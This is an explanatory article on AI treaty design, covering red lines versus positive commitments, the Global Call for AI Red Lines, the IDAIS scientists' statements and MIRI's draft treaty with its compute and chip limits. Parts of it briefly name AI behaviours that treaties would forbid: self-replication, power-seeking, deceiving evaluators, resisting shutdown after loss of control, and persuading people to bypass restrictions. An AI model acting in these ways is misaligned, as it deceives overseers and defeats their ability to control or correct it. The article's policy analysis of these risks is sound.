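# Red lines and positive agreements in international AI treaties

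## Red lines and positive agreements: what the terms mean

An international AI treaty is an agreement in which states accept common rules for developing or using artificial intelligence. It can contain two kinds of promise. A red line is an agreed prohibition that applies in all circumstances to an AI capability, behaviour or use. A positive agreement is a commitment to do something, such as fund, share or jointly build a chosen kind of AI. A paired agreement is a treaty or proposal that joins a prohibition to a positive commitment so that each helps to secure the other.

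Interest in such treaties comes from worry that people could misuse the most capable AI systems or lose control of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made from 2023 onwards, starting from a warning by leading experts that misuse or malfunction of general-purpose AI could end in the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The phrase "red lines" came into wider use after a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists called for them (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). A civil-society campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, took the demand to the United Nations in September 2025. Positive agreements have received less attention in the AI debate, though nuclear and environmental treaties have relied on them for decades.

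### Terms for the technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The terminology is loose. *Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the research field, lists a dozen overlapping names for advanced AI, including "strong AI" and "human-level AI". Treaty drafters must be more precise, because parties that never agreed on what AGI is could argue indefinitely about whether someone had built it.

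Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess and Go programs beat every human player, but the philosopher William MacAskill calls them narrow superintelligence in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Few people want a treaty against such narrow systems. The concern is broad superintelligence, and how quickly it might arrive with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research, engineering and chip design that produce better AI systems.

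Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For the common kind of language model, a rule of thumb multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × (adjustable numbers in the model) × (words or word-pieces in the training data)

A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 10 trillion word-pieces of data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Treaty drafters like this quantity because they can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it measures only what goes into training, and two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in ability. For that reason, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post presenting the proposal by Scholefield and her co-authors, treats a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that selects which models to audit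 for danger.

A technology is dual use if it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. An AI system that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help engineers repair them or help a blackmailer exploit them. Dual use complicates verification, which is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. An inspector who finds a large computing centre in operation still has to determine what it is being used for. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues for a treaty to halt that development, but concedes that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI is one of the hard parts of verifying compliance.

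### What a red line can forbid

The mildest kind of red line forbids a particular use of AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system. Such a ban restricts people and governments but not the technology itself. A military could own an AI system capable of ordering a launch and still comply, as long as humans decided whether to launch.

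A ban on a behaviour applies to the system's design. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to show how this differs from a ban on use. A red line on use bars a police force from running AI surveillance of public spaces. A red line on behaviour requires the developer to build an AI agent that will not track the neighbours' movements even when its owner instructs it to. The two kinds of red line call for different enforcement. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-authors expect enforcement against forbidden uses to rely mostly on penalties after the fact, as with other limits on human conduct. For forbidden behaviours, they would add requirements that developers must meet before release, as aircraft builders must.

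A capability ban forbids the ability itself, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Writers often confuse capability bans with behaviour bans. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists self-replication as a behaviour, yet its sample wording prohibits developing systems "capable of replicating" without human authorisation. A developer would break that rule by building such a system, even if it never copied itself, but would break a pure behaviour rule only once the first copy appeared. A ban on AI that can automate AI research is also a capability ban.

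The last kind forbids an input, most often training above a set amount of compute. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) works largely this way. An input limit is always a proxy for another concern, usually a capability. It is easier to check than the capability but less precise, because it blocks a large model that only reads X-rays and allows a small one that turns out to be dangerous.

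Russell and his co-authors say a red line should be clear, prohibit something obviously unacceptable, and apply across places and times, though they admit that several of their own examples fall short. A ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to specify, because whether a piece of advice helps depends on what the person asking already knows and intends. The essay on the OECD's site suggests marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This suits self-replication, since copying is an identifiable event. "Power-seeking" is harder to define this way, because an AI system that asks for a faster computer to finish its owner's task is also, in a sense, gaining power.

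Even when a red line is clear, someone has to show that a system will stay within it. The essay argues that developers should have to show this in advance, and doubts that the makers of current large language models can. It concludes that developers should change their methods, and that the appropriate level of safety should not depend on what they can already achieve. A government that wants the technology soon may well conclude that it should, and much of the dispute over behavioural red lines is about this question.

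The condition "whatever the circumstances" also excludes some promises that are often called red lines. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* counts this pledge among the red lines that already exist. Strictly, these thresholds are conditional, because a company may cross them once it judges its safeguards good enough.

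### What a positive agreement can promise

Benefit sharing means giving other states access to a technology or its proceeds, often in return for restraint. A government that already receives the useful products of advanced AI has less reason to race to build its own systems, and more to lose if it breaks with the states that supply those products.

States can also pay for research they want done. The scientists who met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists, asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known early statement on red lines, therefore included a positive request as well. Grants are the obvious way to fund such research. MacAskill also suggests prizes and advance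 market commitments, in which governments agree beforehand to buy access to an AI system if somebody builds one that meets a stated standard.

Building something jointly is more demanding, because the parties must agree on staff, sites, how to handle secrets and who controls the product. Proposals range from shared research centres to a single international project to train the most capable models. The single project would also involve a red line, because nobody else would be allowed to train such models.

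Finally, states can pursue differential development, which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. For example, governments might start using AI for forecasting or policy advice before anyone has AI that can automate AI research. This is the hardest positive promise for one state to keep alone, because the order also depends on what rivals build and on which scientific problems turn out to be easy.

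### Obligations of result and obligations of effort

International lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which is a duty to bring something about, from an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to try. A plainer name for the second is "obligation of effort". The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, explained the difference in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state breaches an obligation of result if the result does not come about. It breaches an obligation of effort only if it fails to use all the means at its disposal to achieve the result.

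The Genocide Convention contains both a red line and a positive agreement. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a state can be responsible for committing genocide and, separately, for failing to prevent it. The ban on committing genocide is absolute. According to Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, the duty to prevent it requires a state to take all measures reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. The court held that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, but did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it.

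Most prohibitions are obligations of result and most positive promises are obligations of effort, and contract law offers a good explanation of why. UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces the text of the UNIDROIT Principles, which are model rules for international commercial contracts. Under these rules, a party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. Where a contract leaves it unclear which duty the parties meant, the answer depends on the wording, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The last two factors help explain the difference between AI promises. A government can keep a promise not to train a certain model by doing nothing, at no technical risk and with no help from anyone, whereas a government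 that promises an AI system able to forecast wars may fail through no fault of its own.

One exception to the pattern matters a great deal for AI. Companies build most of the leading systems, so a state that accepts a red line is often promising to control what those companies do. A duty to prevent harm by private parties is normally a duty of effort. According to Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), a commentary on the climate opinion, a state with such a duty must pass suitable rules for private operators, enforce them and monitor the operators, and it is answerable for its own failure to regulate. A red line worded as "each party shall take measures to prevent" is therefore weaker than it looks, because a company could cross it without its government breaking the treaty.

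There are exceptions on the positive side too. A duty to report by a fixed date is a duty of result, and the court classed states' duty to publish national inventories of greenhouse gases this way. It classed the sharing of climate technology as a duty of effort. The disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, sounds like a duty of effort alone, since it commits the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" (quoted in ILPI/UNIDIR's *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, 2016). But in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons*, the ICJ read the clause as also requiring them to achieve nuclear disarmament.

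The court said in 2025 that the distinction between the two types of obligation is not always strict and that neither is automatically more onerous. Courts judge effort by objective standards and expect more of a state with greater means.

### One aim, written twice

Suppose a group of states agrees on the aim "no uncontrolled automation of AI research". As a red line, their treaty might read:

> No party, and no one under a party's jurisdiction, shall train an AI system with more than the agreed amount of compute if that system can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, unless the joint authority has given permission.

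The clause follows MacAskill's suggestion of combining a compute threshold with a test of what the system is for. It allows a very large model for cancer screening, but it also leaves a gap by allowing a small model that turns out to be good at AI research. The permission clause defines "uncontrolled". Without it, the parties would have to decide whether a researcher who approves all of the system's decisions without reading them is in control of it. MacAskill also considers a version with no permits, in which making such a system is illegal outright. He calls the permit version more restrictive and the other riskier. Violations of the permit version can also be caught earlier, because an inspector can notice a missing permit on the first day of training, while a forbidden ability may only show up in later tests.

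Written as a positive agreement, the same aim might become:

> Each party shall spend at least a tenth of its public AI research budget on AI for forecasting, analyzing policy and negotiating agreements, and shall use its best efforts to deploy these systems before any AI can automate AI research without human control.

This clause requires a result (an amount of money) in its first half and an effort in its second. Four possible events show how far the two texts differ.

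| What happens | Under the red line | Under the positive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A company secretly trains a forbidden system, although its government inspected diligently | Breach, because the clause demands a result | Probably no breach |
| A government cuts its spending to half the promised share | No breach | Breach of the spending half |
| A government pays in full, but a state outside the treaty automates AI research first | No breach | No breach, because it did its best |
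| A government pays in full and meanwhile builds a forbidden system without permission | Breach | Spending half kept; the other half open to argument |

As the last row shows, a state bound only by the positive text can meet the requirements that auditors can count and still bring about the outcome everyone feared. The red line alone doesn't require a state to build any forecasting systems, so a state that fully complies may be no better prepared if the line fails. Advocates of paired agreements therefore want both clauses in one treaty.

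The word "meaningfully" will be hard to interpret in any version. One reader of MacAskill's note replied that it would be rather difficult to draw a bright line here. MacAskill responds to this problem by comparing it to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no statute lists every form of it. The comparison works fairly well within a country, where a court can settle doubtful cases, but less well between rival states, which may not accept the same judge.

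### Four questions for every case

Arms-control treaties, environmental treaties and AI proposals differ in almost everything, but the same four questions apply to each of them.

1. What did the parties forbid? The answer should say whether the ban fell on a use, a behaviour, a capability or an input.
2. What did they promise to do, and did they owe a result or only an effort?
3. How could anyone check? A treaty may have good answers for its prohibition and none for its promises, or the reverse.
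4. What happened? For a proposal that no state has adopted, nothing has happened yet. For a treaty in force, the record has to show more than the absence of the forbidden thing, because states also abstain from weapons and technologies that they never wanted.

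## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent campaign for prohibition is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a short public statement urging governments to agree on limits for AI. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025, at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. Three organisations ran the project: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

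More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed the call at its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By mid-2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects for those weapons, as well as leading Chinese scientists and some senior staff of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The article also predicted that the statement would change little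 because of American opposition.

### The deadline and the three pillars

The signatories' one request is for an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers justify the date in the frequently asked questions on the campaign's site, citing forecasts that AI systems might be able to copy themselves across the internet unaided as early as late 2025, with 2027 as the middle estimate. If the agreement came later, AI systems might already have the ability it was meant to forbid.

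The FAQ's timetable is more modest than the request. States would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and consult on a fuller set at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, they would either pass a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or issue a ministerial statement launching them. Had this plan succeeded, 2026 would have ended with the start of treaty talks but no red lines in operation. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. In late November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to develop a risk framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

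The organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms", and an independent body, appointed by the parties, to oversee implementation. The treaty would harmonise rules so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write the audit methods and independently check companies and countries. The organisers think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could do part of this job.

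Most of those institutes would need new powers first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, from the European Union to Kenya. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Independent evaluators elsewhere depend on developers to grant them access, and report getting days with a model rather than weeks.

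None of the three pillars contains a positive promise. All that a state would receive for its restraint is the restraint of others.

### The candidate red lines

The call does not specify any red lines. Its FAQ gives ten examples, six about uses of AI and four about AI behaviours, but the organisers do not endorse specific wording for any of them. To work in a treaty, each would need wording that makes clear in advance what counts as a breach, and others would need a way to detect one.

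The first example forbids handing nuclear launch authority, or "critical command-and-control decisions", to AI. The rule on launch authority is very clear, but it is less clear what counts as a critical command-and-control decision. An AI system that sorts radar signals and warns a president of incoming missiles doesn't decide how to respond, but its warning may in practice determine the response. Both parts of the rule are hard to verify, since a nuclear power is unlikely to let foreigners inspect its command system.

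For lethal autonomous weapons, the example requires "meaningful human control" and an accountable human. In December 2025, The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London to discuss such lines. Its account of the meeting, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, includes a clearer version, under which a person must explicitly confirm every lethal engagement. The participants also saw that this would be hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell an officer who weighs each strike from one who approves whatever the machine proposes.

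The organisers point out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have already accepted a prohibition on mass surveillance and social scoring. The states could agree easily because the UNESCO text is a recommendation and none of them had to say how much surveillance counts as "mass". EU law is more precise and bans specific practices, such as scraping facial images and inferring people's political opinions from biometric data. An auditor could look for these practices in software and purchase records if the government allowed access.

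A ban on AI systems that pass themselves off as human is one of the most clearly defined on the list. A regulator can test a chatbot by asking it whether it is human, though catching a fraudster who runs a private copy is harder.

The example red line on children's safety covers sexual abuse images of children, which are already a criminal matter in many countries, and "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors", which could mean many things. The organisers also want developers to carry out child-rights assessments before release and monitor their systems afterwards. These are duties to act, so the red line includes positive obligations.

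The last of the six uses is superhuman persuasion, which means using a system that exceeds human experts at persuasion to manipulate large populations. An AI system only as persuasive as a good human campaigner would therefore be legal, even if a million copies of it were running. The London participants suggested measuring persuasion with uplift studies, which compare people working alone, people with AI help, and AI alone. They expected disputes over what counts as "material" manipulation and how to prove that a system caused a particular harm.

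The cyberattack example is the most detailed of the behaviours. It forbids the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and lists cases this covers at a minimum. One is an attack that an AI system carries out from start to finish against a hardened target, which testers can try on a simulated network. Another is finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. This second case depends on the defenders as much as on the model, so the same model could cross the line one year and not the next. Because the example forbids only "uncontrolled" release, a company would still be free to build such an agent and sell it to vetted customers.

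The red line on weapons of mass destruction covers AI systems that "facilitate" their development. Read literally, that includes any system that can teach chemistry competently. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 chose a better test, whether AI would "substantially increase" someone's ability to design such a weapon. Uplift studies can address that question, but Schwab and colleagues found only two documents in their sample that mention them, the EU's Code of Practice and a British description of how the government tests models. In March 2026 the OPCW began listing the ways AI could assist chemical weapons, which may give negotiators something more exact.

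The self-replication example also forbids systems capable of "significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. Companies already use AI to train and improve AI, as the London participants noted. Because the improvement is continuous, any threshold for "significant" improvement will look arbitrary. A company could also meet the authorisation requirement with one signature a year.

Finally, the termination principle forbids systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of them. Engineers can test an off switch before release, and an assessment framework in New South Wales includes the question of whether a system will shut down without resistance. But such a test only shows that the switch works while people still control the system, and the rule is about shutting it down after they lose control. A model whose files anyone can download has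 no single off switch, so a strict reading would forbid publishing the files of any model powerful enough to escape control.

Apart from nuclear launch, the examples that are easiest to word and test protect individuals from harm, while those meant to prevent global catastrophe use vague words like "facilitate", "significantly" and "meaningful". This vagueness may be hard to avoid. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. One said that the more concrete a line on self-improving AI becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the danger it is meant to prevent. Another thought that getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare". The interviewees split over whether red lines were a good idea, and sceptics often preferred rules that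 make companies report what they are doing. Their views are only loose evidence about the Global Call, because the interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response, which is closer to an alarm than to a permanent ban.

### The objection that the call commits nobody

Critics immediately noticed that the call did not specify its red lines. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* makes this complaint in its headline and adds that the details left to governments are the hard part. The organisers' definition of a red line is also broad enough to include almost any strict AI law. A signatory worried about killer robots and another worried about mass unemployment could sign the same text while expecting quite different treaties, and no later event could show that either had broken a promise.

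The organisers reply that the definitions must come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". This makes sense, since states would rewrite any wording the campaign gave them, each specific line would probably have lost the campaign some signatures, and a badly drafted ban is awkward to withdraw once 200 famous people have signed it. But these are reasons for writing the definitions later, and they don't remove the objection. The signatories agreed that a list should exist, and the value of that agreement depends on whether somebody writes the list.

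In its first six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries. The organisers report that the same six areas came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The London participants added control of critical infrastructure and a group of human-rights questions. They also discussed red lines much more specific than those in the FAQ. One would ban AI systems from updating their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) while in operation. Another would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial services. An engineer can check both by looking at how a system is built and connected, but participants warned that a capable model might persuade a person to do what it was barred from doing.

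The Future Society says these proposals had support but not full consensus. It also reports broad agreement that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty. The participants thought it more practical to write red lines into public purchasing, financing and the rules for particular industries, and to draft model laws that countries could adapt. Less than three months after the launch, experts convened by one of the campaign's organisers were recommending a slower route than the call had demanded.

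Human-rights organisations define red lines differently. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reserves them for harms that are inherent in a system's purpose, where no safeguard is enough, and leaves other harms to better design and oversight. Its red lines cover social scoring and predictive policing. This test classifies uses of AI fairly well, but it helps little with loss of control, because a system that escapes its operators may have been built for a beneficial purpose, such as curing a disease. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for internationally agreed red lines in September 2026.

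Researchers have not settled what kind of rule they want. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, connects AI red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that some risks are intolerable however well they are managed. The paper then dates the AI effort from the Seoul commitments, which are conditional, so a negotiator who wanted an unconditional ban would have to rewrite most of them.

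### Are bans easier to agree than aims?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, made the case for starting with prohibitions in a statement at the launch. He argued that nations unable to agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (reproduced in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The FAQ calls red lines the lowest common denominator among states, and cites the nuclear and biological weapons treaties that rivals concluded during the Cold War.

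The reasoning is attractive because parties can accept the same ban for different reasons. Suppose three governments consider forbidding AI that helps people make biological weapons. One fears terrorists, another fears its neighbour's laboratories, and the third fears the AI itself. They can agree on the ban without ranking these fears, and each can still use AI as it likes outside the ban. If the same three tried to agree on a direction for AI, they would have to choose which uses to favour, divide the costs and decide who leads.

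However, the reasoning depends on nobody badly wanting the forbidden thing. Few governments want a machine to start a nuclear war, but a government may want automated AI research because it expects new medicines and a military lead. To give that research up, it has to judge that the danger outweighs those gains, which is already a judgement about what AI is for. The state closest to the capability also gives up the most. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that a ban at any near-term threshold might mean "actively harming ourselves".

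Even the campaign's defenders appeal to a direction for AI when asked whether red lines would stop innovation. A moderator raised this question at an event during the same General Assembly session, covered in Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre answered that people can choose a safer and more "pro-human" way to develop AI. That may be right, but his answer relies on the audience sharing a view of where AI should go.

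National law offers some evidence of what states find easy to ban. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, of which 90 concern a use of AI and only 24 a capability. Only one covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capability. The jurisdictions have four rules on loss of control, no two of which share a threshold or a trigger. The United Arab Emirates has an ethical principle against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, New South Wales asks for limits on replication and for kill switches, India calls for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a duty not to proceed. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no means of detecting a breach.

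This is evidence against the view that a common list already exists, but it is weaker evidence about whether states could agree on one. The sample excludes the United States, China and military rules, and a country with no leading AI company has little reason to outlaw capabilities it cannot build, though it might willingly sign a treaty on them. But Schwab and colleagues remark that for many of these states, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is the more pressing concern, and a list of prohibitions does not address it.

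### The scientists' statement of 2024

The consensus statement that IDAIS produced in Beijing eighteen months before the Global Call does address benefits. Many of the same people signed both documents. The scientists listed five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and deception. The deception red line forbids systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are likely or able to cross one of the other four, because tests for those are worthless if a system can fool its examiners.

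The statement also covers enforcement in more detail. Governments would register models and training runs above a set size or capability, and developers would have to show that their systems stay within the lines. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists returned to this last idea later in 2024, in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* from IDAIS's Venice meeting.

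The positive measures include spending a third of AI research and development budgets on safety, a demand that dates from the first meeting in the series, held in Oxford in 2023. That version, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, asked developers to spend the third themselves and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. The Beijing statement repeated the figure and also called for multilateral institutions to share AI's benefits broadly.

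The result comes close to a paired agreement. Safety spending directly supports the prohibitions because it pays for the tests that show whether a system has crossed a red line. Auditors would first have to settle what counts as safety research, though. Market access gives states a material reason to comply. Benefit sharing is less closely tied to the prohibitions, because the scientists ask for both restraint and shared benefits without making one a condition of the other.

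Agreeing on aims does not always seem to be much harder than agreeing on bans. Chinese and Western scientists wrote this document, which contains both positive measures and specific prohibitions, in two days, and Chinese officials who met them were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. However, the scientists spoke only for themselves and had no national budget to commit. When the Global Call later gathered former presidents, economists and novelists around the same concern, its text left out both the positive measures and the specific prohibitions. The broad coalition seems to have had as much trouble agreeing on the exact wording of a ban as on a common aim.

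The scientists' most recent statement, from London in 2026, starts from a fear that rival governments share. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes its warning that people with little technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse will follow soon after. As Segerie's argument predicts, states can worry about the same attackers without sharing a vision of AI. Yet most of the scientists' requests are for positive measures, which include protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on leading models and building the capacity to test them.

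## A draft treaty to forbid superintelligence

The Global Call left the wording of its red lines to governments. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, released a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they later revised. Its fifteen articles include definitions, numerical limits, inspection rights and terms for withdrawal. No state has adopted it, but it is the most detailed attempt so far to work out what a ban on superintelligence would require of the states that joined.

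Under Article I, each party undertakes not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. This is an obligation of result, so making an effort is not enough. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that ability, the parties will presume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the agreement's training limits without authorisation. This presumption makes the limits much more important in practice than the definition.

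### The limits on training

The agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must disclose its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for permission. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission. The agreement also bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. This ban is meant to limit how much developers can improve the many large models that anyone can already download, since a treaty cannot recall them.

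These limits are far below what companies use for their leading models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, took about four times as much compute as the agreement would allow.

MIRI did not think the frontier models of 2025 posed the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. It set the limit below the compute used to train them because nobody knows how much a superintelligence would require. It argues that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. It also concedes that the limit is a gamble, since 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough to produce a superintelligence.

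The Coalition Technical Body, which runs the system day to day, can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. Some of these exceptions could allow work that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The current draft of the treaty changed who approves medium-sized training runs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, required developers to seek approval from a new international agency with a fifteen-member council. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. In the current version, inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the training site and approve each run in writing, and either can refuse. A group of Brazilian hospitals that wanted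 to train a medium-sized model would need the consent of two foreign governments, unless the technical body had already exempted medical models.

### Why the training limit leads to sixteen chips

A ban on large training runs only works if someone monitors everyone who has enough hardware for such a run. The agreement therefore requires owners to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100, an Nvidia chip, is the unit of measurement, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist could afford.

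The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on paper, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, then:

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

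The drafters' own estimates are shorter, at 7.3 days and two years. They assume the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and keeps the chips working at half their maximum rate. Either way, the owner of an unregistered cluster could reach the monitored range quickly but would need years to reach the banned range.

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each |
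|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Permission and monitoring | 18 days to five years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions | More than five years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than six months |

The same calculation can run in the other direction, to find how many chips an owner may keep without registering them:

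number of chips = training limit ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds until the limit is reached)

As algorithms improve, the parties would have to lower the training limit. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The registration threshold would have to fall too, or an unregistered owner could reach the new limit sooner. To preserve the five-year margin, the parties would have to lower the threshold from 16 chips to about five after the first year and to fewer than two after the second. After the third, even a single H100 would exceed it.

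Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Another discovery of that size would reduce the 16 chips to about two, possibly with little warning. If such progress continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

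### Finding and gathering the chips

Each party has 120 days to find all clusters above the threshold and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. The parties must update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory onwards. If the technical body cannot determine what a registered cluster is doing, the operator must switch it off.

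The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, even by the drafters' own estimates. According to the schedule in an appendix to the agreement, governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A party that followed this schedule would be in breach of the treaty for most of those two years.

MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor 16-chip clusters reliably. The drafters expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 could be quite difficult. A somewhat larger hidden cluster would be more dangerous than a 16-chip one, because on their figures 100 chips could reach the banned range in about four months and 1,000 could do it in 12 days.

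### The restrictions on research

Since better algorithms would undermine the limits, the agreement also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training across many unmonitored sites, improving the manufacture of AI chips, and designing faster or more efficient ones. Distributed training matters because a developer who could link many groups of 15 chips over the internet would not need a registered cluster. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

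The technical body sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which scientists may do under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. A party must not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track individually. The main hardware companies employ around a million people, so the drafters suggest monitoring those companies instead of individuals.

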